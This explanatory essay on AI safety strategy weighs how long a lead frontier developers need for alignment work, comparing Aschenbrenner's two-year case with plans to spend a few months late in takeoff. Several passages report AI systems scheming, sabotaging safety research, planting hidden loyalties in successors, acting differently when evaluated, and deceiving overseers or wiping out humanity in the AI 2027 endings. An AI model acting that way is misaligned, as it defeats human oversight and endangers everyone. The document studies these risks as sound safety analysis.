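# How Much Lead Time AI Safety Work Needs, and How Competition Shortens It

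## What a lead in AI development is, and what it gives time for

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build artificial intelligence that matches and then surpasses people at all intellectual work. Many researchers expect the greatest danger when AI systems do most of the research that produces their successors, because progress could then become too fast for people to check. A developer that reaches that stage ahead of its rivals can slow down and make its systems safe before going further, but only until a rival catches up. Forecasters, safety researchers and company staff disagree about how long this lead would have to be and whether anyone should try to gain one.

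### The basic terms

A *lead* is the time, in calendar months, that a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. A developer *spends* its lead (some writers say "burns") when it slows or pauses capability work and does safety work while still ahead. Most of that safety work aims at *alignment*, making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety laboratory Apollo Research, says that no leading company has yet found a clear method for alignment.

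*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field, and *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to surpassing human experts in every field. The shorter takeoff is, the more of it a given lead covers. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give a median estimate of about a year for its length, counting from the first AI that outperforms the best human programmer. They gave wide error margins, relied heavily on intuition and have since reworked the model. If takeoff lasts a year, a developer with a two-year lead would finish it before its nearest rival entered it. If the lead were only two months, the rival would also be in takeoff for the last ten of those twelve months.

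*Handoff* is the point when AI systems replace people in the work of making later AI systems safe. It may have no clear date. Pistillo and colleagues describe a gradual transfer of all AI research, in which AI agents first do the work, then review one another's work, and finally make decisions such as which experiments to run and whether to deploy a model. They say that companies have handed over nearly all the work and much of the review, and that people still make the consequential decisions.

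A developer needs some of its lead before it hands control to AI systems and some after. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* divides the lead between these two periods. The months before the handoff make the first AI systems in charge more trustworthy, and the months left over give those systems time to align their successors before outside threats, such as a reckless competitor, force them to hurry.

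A *race* is a competition in which arriving first is worth much more than arriving second. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, caution that AI development may not fit that description. Latecomers can use the pioneer's research and enter the market when it is better understood, and there may be no finishing line, only a continual contest to stay in front. In such a contest, they note, the further ahead the front-runner is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. A lead can therefore reduce the pressure to rush as well as provide time. A *common rule*, a limit on speed or risk that binds every developer, reduces that pressure in a different way, because it lets a developer slow down without losing its place.

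### Three kinds of lead

"The lead" in AI can mean any of three gaps. The gap between one company and another matters most when a company decides on its own whether to pause, because its lead over its closest competitor, wherever that competitor is, limits how long it can pause and stay ahead. Such leads have mostly been short. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch's capability index for about a year from March 2023, and no other model has stayed at the top as long.

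A country's lead is the gap between its best developer and the best developer elsewhere, and it can be much longer than any company's lead over its nearest rival. Suppose the top American developer is one month ahead of its American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. Acting alone, it can use one month for safety work before its rival catches up. If the US government held all American developers to the same pace, they could use nine. A national lead is therefore useful for safety only if someone can restrain all the country's developers at once.

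The remaining gap is between the models a company keeps to itself and those the public can use. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney give an example from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 but held back for months another model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. This gap shows how far outsiders are behind the company, but not how far the company is from a rival, which has unreleased models of its own.

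Confusing this gap with a lead over competitors causes two mistakes. First, people who compare released models will misjudge which company is ahead if one company releases its models sooner after building them than the other does. Second, people may think a company has lost some of its lead by postponing a release for more testing, when it has lost none because its staff are already using that model to build the next one.

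### What the time is for

Askell and colleagues describe responsible development as testing a system while building it, studying its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it. This takes time because it uses people and computers that could otherwise have produced a less constrained system sooner.

Staff need to test what a new model can do and whether it does things they never intended. This has become harder as models have improved. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently. Standard alignment tests recently failed to tell ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is aligned, and stronger evidence takes longer to gather.

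When testers find bad behaviour, someone has to trace it to a cause and retrain the model. A plan on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this cycle. Staff audit the model as they build it, using several methods at once. If they see a warning sign, they look for the approximate cause, rewind fine-tuning (the later stage of training, which shapes behaviour) as far as necessary, and try again. They stop when the model appears well aligned, or change plans when it keeps failing in the same way. Nobody can know in advance how many rounds this will take, so the delay is hard to plan for. If the fault lies deeper than fine-tuning, the company may have to repeat a full training run. Such runs can now take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), so a single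 repeat could use up more than a two-month lead.

Security work has to start even earlier. Stealing a copy of a model eliminates its developer's lead, so defences must be in place before the model exists. The blog Cold Takes estimates that building systems secure enough for very high-stakes AI could easily take years.

Outside evaluators, who have no stake in the release, examine a model when it is nearly finished. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of public information, notes that many models went through outside evaluation for an undisclosed period.

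Much of this work needs to happen before a company uses a model internally, not just before it sells access. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent used for AI research could tamper with its successor's training or sabotage the tests meant to catch it. Each generation could then pass its faults on to a more capable one.

The *safety tax*, which many writers call the alignment tax, is the extra time or computing power a safe system needs compared with an unsafe one, or the performance it gives up. The entry *alignment tax* on the forum LessWrong describes a range from no tax at all to a worst case in which aligning a system makes it useless. It credits the researcher Paul Christiano with separating two responses, being willing to bear the tax and doing research to reduce it. A longer lead makes the tax easier to bear, and research that reduces the tax also reduces the lead a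 developer needs.

The alignment tax is a popular idea but loosely defined. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, could not find a mathematical definition of it. For the period after handoff, Redwood Research suggests a practical measure, the months of lead that AI systems would need to keep their successors safe while software improves rapidly, and uses three months as an example.

### The basic sum

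The *margin* is what remains of the lead after the delay that safety work causes:

margin = lead − delay

Suppose testing, repair and review delay a developer by five months. If its lead is two months, the rival catches up three months before the work is done, and the developer must either cut the work short or let the rival go first. If its lead is 24 months, it finishes the work and is still 19 months ahead.

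Safety work uses up a developer's lead only when it delays capability work. Safety research done alongside capability work, or finished beforehand, doesn't reduce the lead. In practice, a developer also has to guess how large its lead is, because it can't see its rivals' unreleased models.

Waiting has its own risks, so even a large margin does not justify waiting indefinitely. The *hazard* is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. A steady hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a nearly 10 percent chance of catastrophe over ten months. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* lists nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the dangers that build up during a long delay. A pause reduces total risk only if it lowers the later risk by more than the extra months add.

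### Calendar time and research time

AI can increase how much research developers do in a month. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure this increase with a progress multiplier. If developers using AI make as much software progress in one week as they would in five weeks without it, the multiplier is five. At a multiplier of ten, they make 20 months' worth of progress in two months.

Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of AI taking over AI research completely. A year's progress would then take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that research effort keeps yielding returns at the rates past data suggest and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, slows progress. Present gains are far smaller. Pistillo and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified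 tasks at about twice their earlier rate, probably partly because of AI.

Faster research helps a leader because it can use its AI systems for safety work and finish in two months some research that used to take 20. But a rival with equally fast research can also catch up sooner, so a 20-month lead shrinks to two months even though the developers are as far apart as before. And if the leader keeps building, people have only two months to examine changes that would once have taken 20 months to arrive.

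People, meanwhile, read and think at their old speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that AI which made coding about 100 times faster would speed up research as a whole only about fivefold, because teams would still wait for experiments to run and discuss what the results meant. The same arithmetic applies to safety work. Let A be the months of work that AI can speed up, H the months that people must do themselves, and s the speed-up:

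delay = A/s + H

For illustration, take ten months of work that AI can speed up and four months of human review, one after the other.

| Speed-up (s) | Delay in months | Margin with a 2-month lead | Margin with a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | −12 | 10 |
| 10 times | 5 | −3 | 19 |
| 100 times | 4.1 | −2.1 | 19.9 |

Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speed-up saves less than a month, while halving the human review at the tenfold speed would save two months. The table also makes the long lead look more useful than it is, because it keeps the lead at 24 months even if rivals speed up too.

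Companies therefore have a strong motive to reduce human involvement. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, and that people read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts the company's automated monitors flag each week. Leaving more of the checking to AI would shorten the delay but might provide weaker assurance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors in automated alignment research will probably be harder to spot than errors in human work, partly because research agents share weights and training data and so tend to make the same mistakes.

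Governments would face the same mismatch. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical twentieth century that runs at ten times its actual speed, in which the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

### Four positions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a lead of two years leaves room for safety, but one of two months doesn't. Others think a few months can be enough if the leader uses them at the right moment and has AI do much of the work. The AI Futures Project thinks no lead won by racing is long enough. Its *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Still others object to seeking a lead at all, because they think the attempt makes rivals hurry and leaves everyone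 less time.

Part of the disagreement is about how many calendar months safety work takes and how many of those months AI can save. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current course will not provide that time. People also disagree about how large leads are, whether they last, how much competition reduces the effort developers put into safety, and whether a developer with a lead would use it for safety work.

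## The case that two years of lead leave room for safety and two months do not

The best-known argument for a long lead comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who spent a year on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In June 2024, after OpenAI had fired him, he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on how the race to build superintelligence would unfold. "A 2 year vs. a 2 month lead could easily make all the difference," he wrote. He argued that with only two months, "we have no margin at all for safety", while a healthy lead, "say 2 years", would give the leader time to deal with the dangers that arise around and after superintelligence.

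Both figures are round numbers. In his earlier chapter on security, Aschenbrenner contrasts a lead of one to two years with a lead of one to two months, but he never calculates a threshold between them. The closest he comes to estimating the time needed is his example of a six-month delay in the middle of takeoff to gain more assurance about safety.

He means the national lead that the United States and its democratic allies hold over China. He says Western developers would have to coordinate before they could use it, and he expects the US government to bring them together in a single project, much as it organised the building of the atomic bomb.

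### Why two months would be too short

The argument starts with the speed of takeoff. Once AI can do an AI researcher's job, a developer could run the equivalent of about 100 million researchers. Because they would have to share a limited supply of computing power for experiments, Aschenbrenner estimates that a million times more research effort would speed up progress only tenfold. That would still fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. He counts that decade as five orders of magnitude, or a 100,000-fold gain in what a developer gets from the same computing power. Gains of about that size separated GPT-2, which he compares to a preschool child, from GPT-4, which he compares to a bright high-school student.

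Safety methods that work at the start of such a year may fail before it ends. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model behave more like the better-rated ones. Raters can't judge work they don't understand, so if an AI system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, they wouldn't know whether the code contained a hidden back door. Early systems may reason in readable English, but Aschenbrenner expects later ones to stop doing so, because there are probably more efficient ways to reason. Failures would also become more serious, from a chatbot that says something offensive to a system that escapes and hacks the military. He therefore wants developers to have extremely high confidence in their methods before every tenfold step.

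Five steps in twelve months would come about ten weeks apart, so a rival two months behind would be less than one step behind. Any pause long enough to study a new system properly could let that rival take the lead.

Aschenbrenner thinks the leader would be afraid to let this happen, because a small lead in superintelligence could decide a war. He compares it to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce a similar mismatch, and that a lead of months might be enough. He imagines a dilemma in which alignment tests look ambiguous and the people in charge would like to postpone the next training run by three months, but then they hear that China has stolen their model and begun its own takeoff.

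### What the leader would do with two years

A developer two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead, in Aschenbrenner's phrase. It could pause for six months in the middle of takeoff and still be 18 months ahead, or keep going while moving much of its computing power from capability work to alignment. Political leaders would have more time to make decisions. If the new AI systems made it possible to build a new weapon of mass destruction, the developer could use them to develop defences before a rival had the weapon too.

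His plan is to align systems somewhat smarter than people and then hand them the remaining research on aligning superintelligence, which he does not expect people to finish alone. To align those first systems, he relies on AI assistants that help people check the work of other AI systems, and on research into whether honesty learned on easy problems carries over to hard ones. He also hopes for tools that can detect lying from a model's internal workings. Researchers would plant faults in models to see whether safety training removed them. At the handoff, people would have to decide whether to believe what the AI systems told them about alignment, and a long lead would give them more time to decide.

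Aschenbrenner expects some failures, so he would keep the most advanced systems on computers with no outside connection and have other AI systems monitor them. The monitoring might take as much computing power as the monitored systems' own work. These precautions slow a developer down, which uses up some of its lead.

A long lead would also let the United States bargain from strength. Once China could see that it was going to lose, the United States would promise not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and give up its own attempt to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner models this deal on the nuclear non-proliferation regime and sees little hope of a treaty before China expects to lose. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union could reduce their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept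 thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have gained either side little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheated on a pause could win outright.

However, the offer would come at a dangerous time, because a country that expects to fall irreversibly behind has the strongest motive to sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres just before that happens. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this risk and intends the offer partly to prevent such an attack. But China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that would soon be strong enough to break it.

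### What the argument takes for granted

Extra months help only if people can use them to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner is confident that they can, at least for systems slightly smarter than people. He points out that models often behave as intended in situations their training did not cover, so a model trained to behave well in English usually behaves well in French too. He also cites an experiment he and colleagues ran at OpenAI, in which a small model's supervision of a larger one carried across some but not all of the gap in ability between them. He warns against assuming that superintelligence will behave like present models, and he calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan". *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his forecasts, counts research on deceptive behaviour in AI as evidence against his optimism.

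The leader must also be willing to stop. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that no AI company had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety, which is partly why he wants a government project. He is not confident that it would be competent, but he thinks that leaving superintelligence to start-ups would be much closer to "praying for the best". He also thinks that a lead of a few months could decide a war, and a government that believes this will be reluctant to give up six months of its lead, even if it has 24.

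Theft could also erase a lead. With a stolen model that could automate AI research, China could begin its own takeoff at once. Aschenbrenner thinks adequate defences would take years to build, a view also found in Cold Takes. He notes that in 2024 Google DeepMind rated itself at level zero on its own security scale, on which level four offers some chance of resisting the most capable states. A developer that reached takeoff without such defences would have to go ahead and risk losing the model, or stop to build them and use up its lead. Aschenbrenner argues that strict security is in the country's interest even if it slows research. A company that slows by 10 percent may lose ground to its competitors, but a country is better off keeping 90 percent of its progress to itself than letting a rival copy all of it.

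The argument also requires that the United States have good reason to fear coming second. Aschenbrenner thinks that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, and he expects China to take fewer precautions while developing it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, would also much prefer an American victory. But he sees only about a 25 percent chance that a Chinese victory would lead to a dystopia and an American one would not, which is the outcome that would justify the greatest fear. If he is right, the United States could justify pausing with a smaller lead, provided that China had its own systems under control, because a rival that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, whatever its politics.

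The argument is urgent only if takeoff is near. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questions the assumptions behind the forecast that AI will match people at intellectual work by 2027. If AI reaches that level several years later, alignment researchers gain those years whether or not any developer has a lead over its rivals.

### When the length of the lead decides the outcome

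Even if all these assumptions hold, the argument works only if safety requires a delay of between two months and two years. The pauses of three and six months that Aschenbrenner mentions fall within that range, but he offers them as illustrations and gives no evidence for their length. Other people's estimates of the time needed vary widely.

His account may also require more than one pause, because he wants new assurance before each of the five tenfold steps. The table shows how the pauses would add up if the leader stopped all capability work before each step and its rival never stopped.

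| Pause before each step | Total delay in months | Margin with a 2-month lead | Margin with a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1.6 | 0.4 | 22.4 |
| 3 months | 15 | −13 | 9 |
| 6 months | 30 | −28 | −6 |

The difference between a two-month lead and a two-year lead matters only if each step requires a pause of between 12 days and nearly five months. Both leads allow shorter pauses, such as ten days, and neither allows longer ones, such as six months.

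Mowshowitz makes the same point more generally. He thinks the strategy helps only in a narrow range of cases, where extra time near the end is both necessary and sufficient. If alignment is easier than that, the leader has taken on the risks of a race unnecessarily, and if it is harder, the leader fails anyway. A range in which the longest pause is twelve times the shortest is not obviously narrow, but nobody has shown that the time actually needed falls within it.

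A complete stop is also the most expensive way to use a lead. Suppose the leader slows to a fraction *f* of its rival's speed. It then loses 1 − *f* months of its lead every month, so a lead of *L* months lasts for:

time until the rival catches up = *L* / (1 − *f*)

A two-month lead lasts four months if the leader slows to half its rival's speed, and 20 months if it slows to 90 percent. Some safety work would slow the leader even less. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten essay of November 2025, estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent. If that means a 2 percent slowdown, two years of it would use up about half a month of lead.

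A developer two months ahead has time for testing, monitoring and a good deal of alignment research alongside its capability work, so "no margin at all" is too strong. But it doesn't have time for the long pause that Aschenbrenner thinks may be necessary.

A two-year lead doesn't make anyone safer if the developer keeps racing at full speed, because it gains no extra time to study its systems. It may keep racing because it doesn't know how far ahead it is. Mowshowitz notes that a leader will use its lead to slow down only if it is confident of having one.

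*Winning Arms Races* raises a further doubt about what the winner of an arms race would do next. The winner could ask its AI systems for a way out, but this would not help if it refused to carry out any of the workable answers. The essay gives the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who proposed an immediate nuclear attack on Moscow early in the Cold War. The attack might have preserved American supremacy, but it was never going to happen. Aschenbrenner does say what he would do with the time, and a six-month pause is far easier to accept than a nuclear attack. But leaders would still have to give up part of their advantage when they valued it most.

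### Harder problems and hurried decisions

Mowshowitz agrees with Aschenbrenner that more time would help, but he thinks alignment is harder, because people will have to get it right on the first try and simple rules will not restrain a system much smarter than its makers. He gives a leader with several extra years and favourable conditions about a 40 percent chance of success, and a leader with little time and no solution already in hand about 10 percent. He is not confident in either number, and other people he respects would put the first below 1 percent. Taken at face value, his estimates support Aschenbrenner's comparison, since the extra years make success four times as likely, but failure is still more likely than success even with a long lead.

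He adds that nobody will know in advance which system is the first dangerous one, and that a leader can probably pause only once. If it pauses too early, it uses up its lead studying systems that may not yet show the problem, and if it waits too long, the dangerous system already exists. With a longer lead, it can pause early with less risk of being overtaken, but it still won't know when to begin.

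Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thinks the timetable is unrealistic. In *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* (2024), he compares the plan to asking a large government bureaucracy to open a thirty-digit combination lock. Officials would have to oversee the invention of new scientific fields and settle a long list of technical questions in weeks or months, while many of their advisers held mistaken views about alignment. Forecasters have already found that safety research moves more slowly than they expected and capabilities advance faster. Even a faultless effort could fail if superintelligence proved cheap to train, because the United States could not keep it to itself for long enough.

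Bensinger thinks the United States should lead an international ban on AI smarter than people. He argues that this would require much less of governments, which often ban far less dangerous things, and that China has so far shown little interest in a race.

Part of his objection applies mainly to short leads. By Aschenbrenner's figures, a leader could use a 24-month lead to add almost five months to the ten weeks between steps, giving officials about seven months to decide whether to trust each new system. That is still very little time if the decision depends on a scientific breakthrough, which nobody can schedule.

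A commenter on Bensinger's response offers the best defence of the plan as a whole. The commenter argues that trying to convince every important government that AI will probably end in disaster is very unlikely to succeed, and that even a small lapse in enforcing a ban could be catastrophic because chips and algorithms would keep improving. Which plan looks more reckless depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of disaster is 5 percent, staking everything on a ban seems riskier than racing, and the reverse seems true at 90 percent. This is a fair reply to Bensinger's confidence in a ban, but it gives no reason to think that two years would be enough to solve alignment.

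Other critics, including *Against Aschenbrenner*, charge that arguments like this one help to create the race they describe.

### How his forecasts about the race have fared

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds his dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Investment in AI has grown even faster than he predicted. He expected the US government to tighten security as the stakes grew, but the review points instead to commercial deals and looser chip export controls. By mid-2026 there was little public evidence of the all-out Chinese state effort he had told Americans to plan for. The US government project he forecast for 2027 or 2028 is not yet due.

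Aschenbrenner's forecast about leads has been his least accurate, and it matters most to his case for safety. He expected a few American developers to move far ahead of everyone else unless they let their secrets leak, with freely downloadable models a couple of years behind. By 2026 Chinese developers were releasing such models within months of the best American ones. Some of that progress came from their own inventions, and American companies allege that some came from training on American models' answers, which a rival can do without stealing the models. The present gap is therefore much closer to the two months he feared than to the two years he wanted.

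## The case that a few months can suffice if they are spent well

A developer with a lead of only a few months needs a plan it can carry out in that time. In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complained in *What's the short timeline plan?* about the lack of detailed public plans for a world in which AI can replace a top researcher by 2027. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project have since written one, which they call a very rough draft. It is an alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*.

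*AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China, but it also describes what might happen without one. The roadmap deals mainly with one such alternative, Plan C, or "Burn the Lead". It assumes that a responsible company is ahead and that a rival, American or foreign, will overtake it within one to 12 months if it stops. The company's leaders will make major sacrifices, perhaps slowing down for several months, to avoid an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize control from people. But they are still inclined to press on, and will accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning. The plan would also suit a US government that wanted to restrain American companies as much as it could without losing to China.

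Greenblatt and Larsen's plan can fit into a few months because it leaves most of alignment to AI. People only have to make one generation of AI systems, about as capable as top human experts, trustworthy enough to take over the work. In the Redwood Research essay on deferring to AIs, Greenblatt and his colleague Julian Stastny argue that this generation need not be perfect, because if it is aligned and wise enough, it will make its successors more so, and they will do the same for theirs. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this can happen, but he doesn't know how hard it would be to start the process.

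### The four phases

The preparation phase has already begun. During this phase, AI systems are too weak to threaten humanity directly and don't yet transform safety research. It ends when AI makes researchers and engineers at an AI company about three times as productive, or can do nearly all of a senior research engineer's job.

In the mitigation phase, the company keeps building more capable systems and gives them safety work. These systems may be able to *scheme*, which means working against their developers while pretending to cooperate. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that a scheming AI will plant a hidden loyalty in the next model. Their second worry is that it will sabotage safety research. The company's oversight of its AI systems therefore has to remain effective until the handoff.

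The pause begins when AI systems have enough general ability to take over both AI research and safety research, even if nobody can yet trust them to do so. The company stops raising their general ability and spends most of its lead making them trustworthy and better at safety work. The pause should be longer if the company finds signs of scheming, and shorter if a rival is catching up quickly.

After the handoff, the AI systems manage the rest of takeoff. They have to keep each new generation aligned while staying ahead of rivals, or find a way to stop them. Greenblatt and Larsen would rather the company make this handoff deliberately than let responsibility shift to AI gradually.

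### Why the pause comes late

A month's pause produces more safety research when AI does more of the work. Greenblatt expects AI to speed up safety research less than capability research, because safety questions are more confused and the answers are harder to check. One of his rough estimates uses this formula:

safety speed-up = (capability speed-up)^0.6

When AI makes capability researchers three times as productive, it would make safety researchers only 1.9 times as productive. When it makes capability researchers 15 times as productive, which Greenblatt associates with AI that outperforms the best human programmers, it would make safety researchers about five times as productive. These estimates cover only labour, and research also needs computing power, so it might speed up less overall. Another advantage of a late pause is that researchers can study systems close to the ones they will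 have to trust.

Waiting longer for smarter systems would probably gain little. They would produce research faster than people could understand it, and the company would have to hold them back until people caught up. They would also be harder to align and more likely to scheme. Systems no smarter than top human experts might work more than 30 times as fast as people, so Redwood Research recommends a handoff to systems only slightly more capable than the handoff requires.

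The argument assumes that the company can reach this level safely. Greenblatt and Larsen knowingly accept some risk of losing control on the way, in return for more time at the point where they think it matters most. They also don't know where that level is. Larsen's 80 percent range for how much AI would be speeding up AI research by then is five to 100 times. The range is wide partly because AI may be slow to master the open-ended, almost philosophical reasoning that some safety research needs. If so, capability research could already be extremely fast by the time the pause began. A member of the *AI 2040* team, replying to a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, concedes that making AI good enough at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

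### A six-month lead, spent early and late

Suppose a company with a six-month lead stops all capability work when it pauses. If it pauses early, before AI is much help, it does six months of safety research at normal speed and has no lead left. If it waits until AI makes safety research five times as fast, and keeps one month in reserve for after the handoff, it does 25 months' worth. With a lead of *L* months, a reserve of *r* months and a speed-up of *s*:

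safety research done = *s* × (*L* − *r*)

| Lead in months | Early pause, normal speed, no reserve | Late pause, five times the speed, one month in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 25 |
| 12 | 12 | 55 |

By this count, the late pause is better for any lead longer than about five weeks. With a lead of one month, the shortest that Greenblatt and Larsen plan for, the reserve leaves no time for a pause.

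The calculation assumes that the lead will still be six months when the late pause begins. It will probably have shrunk by then, because rivals will have AI researchers too. That weakens the case for waiting, but the late pause would still produce more research than the early one if at least 2.2 months of the lead remained.

A more serious problem is that the sum counts a month of AI research as equal to a month of human research. If people can't tell good safety research from plausible nonsense, much of those 25 months could be worthless, and if the AI systems are scheming, some of the work could be sabotage. People would also have only five months to make sense of the research, a month less than in the early pause. The sum leaves out the chance of a disaster before the late pause begins, too.

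The sum also leaves out the safety research the company does alongside its capability work before the pause, and the extra value of studying more capable systems. Both omissions make the late pause look worse than it is.

### When to pause earlier or later

A company with a large lead can pause early and still have enough time for the main pause. Greenblatt and Larsen think this is unlikely under Plan C, but Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would allow it. A company may also have to stop early if it doubts that its oversight will work on smarter systems.

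Poor security can also be a reason to slow down early. If China's progress depends mostly on models and algorithms that leak from American companies, then when those companies agree to slow down together, China slows down too, and they lose almost none of their lead. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that in this case the American companies could go only as fast as China would by default. They might never stop completely, but they would have more time throughout takeoff. Aschenbrenner is right that a company can lose its lead through theft, but a rival that depends on theft can't easily overtake the company it steals from.

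Continuing past the usual stopping point makes sense if the company can reliably prevent scheming in smarter systems and still has work to do before the handoff. In a desperate case, where the company's leaders refuse to stop at all, its safety staff might have to wait for more capable AI to help them finish even the basic preparations.

### How a small lead could grow

The one-month reserve in the example comes from Redwood Research. Greenblatt guesses that AI systems which start out well aligned would have more than a 90 percent chance of managing the remaining risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. He doesn't expect anyone to know the right amount to reserve when the time comes. If a company keeps too little, its AI systems could be unable to deal with an approaching rival. The company would then have to make them more capable, which would leave them even less time.

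A month might be enough because AI systems could use it to gain more time. They could coordinate with rivals, push for regulation or publish alignment methods that make other developers' systems safer. Publishing works only if the methods have a low safety tax, meaning they slow development only a little, because a company racing hard won't adopt them otherwise. If the tax stays high, Greenblatt and Larsen see three other ways to prevent a misaligned superintelligence: staying ahead of every rival, getting governments to restrict rivals, or sabotaging them, which could mean that one company takes over the world.

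They want the company to start buying time well before the handoff. It could use AI to develop better ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement, or to give governments convincing demonstrations of the danger. They also list weapons research that would help the leading country stay ahead, though they warn that AI systems might hijack the weapons.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, has argued that a small lead for cautious developers could grow into a large one. If a cautious developer is several months ahead and its first roughly human-level AI systems are safe, it can set huge numbers of them to work on alignment. If they found alignment methods that took little time or money to use, other developers could be careful without falling behind. The same AI systems could look for evidence of danger, which might persuade careless developers to become cautious. The cautious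 developers could then together support standards and monitoring that slowed down the rest. At each step they would control a larger share of the world's AI, which they could use for the next step.

Karnofsky thinks aligning those first systems might be trivial or extremely hard, and his argument works only if it is fairly easy and the leader really is cautious. He admits that outsiders can't easily tell whether a leader is cautious, because a company can always say it must hurry now to do good later. He discloses an interest in the question, since his wife is the president of Anthropic.

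Growth in computing power and better algorithms would also help rivals. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman on a developer with only a sixteenth of the resources of those obeying a safety standard. If the computing power available to AI, adjusted for better algorithms, grows at least fourfold a year, that developer could pose the same danger within two years. Shulman thinks the extra months are still worth having because they might be enough to make alignment work. But cautious developers can't rely on a head start for long, so they have to use it to restrain their rivals.

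### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a forecast that Kokotajlo and colleagues published as a story in April 2025, shows a company using a short lead. OpenBrain, a fictional American company where AI does most of the research, is only two months ahead of a Chinese rival when its staff find signs that its newest model is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model, and the story splits into two endings.

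In the race ending, the committee keeps the model running with superficial fixes. The model builds a successor that is loyal to it, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the model, discovers that it has been deceiving them and shuts it down. OpenBrain returns to older models and builds a new series from them that its staff can trust more. To protect its lead, the US government gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of the other leading American companies, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

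The new series leads to Safer-4, which makes nearly all the important decisions. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) uses it as an example of an AI that is in charge in practice while people keep formal authority. Safer-4 negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the committee raises no objections. Whenever its members objected in the past, Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong, and they ended up agreeing.

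The story shows how a company might spend a two-month lead, but it is poor evidence that two months are enough. OpenBrain survives the delay partly because the government more than doubles OpenBrain's share of computing power, and its researchers find a good enough alignment method in time because the authors chose that outcome. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), calls the ending more a "hail mary pass" (a desperate long throw late in an American football game) than a plan. He thinks the authors made the story end well to show that a good outcome was possible in theory.

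The Plan C chapter of *AI 2040* begins with a less orderly slowdown (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). Talks with China fail because the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading American company reluctantly pauses just before AI can do all of its research. Competitors catch up, and the companies tell the president that they can spend 20 percent of their computing power on safety research and still move comfortably faster than China. They start up again, and the chapter refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for the rest of the story.

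### Letting a rival overtake

A company could also stop building more capable systems and let a rival pass it, which Greenblatt and Larsen call "self immolation". The company would put all its people and computers into safety research and preparations for a handoff, then give the results to whichever developer carried one out. It could keep working after it lost its lead, but the results would have to be ready before the new leader needed them. Giving up first place would also show governments and competitors that the company's fears were sincere.

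One objection to stepping aside is that the new leader might not use the research, or might use it badly. Greenblatt and Larsen take this objection seriously, but warn that it is convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead. They think it quite plausible that, in hindsight, people will see stepping aside as the obviously moral choice. They also think companies are very unlikely to do it, because chief executives will insist on keeping the lead.

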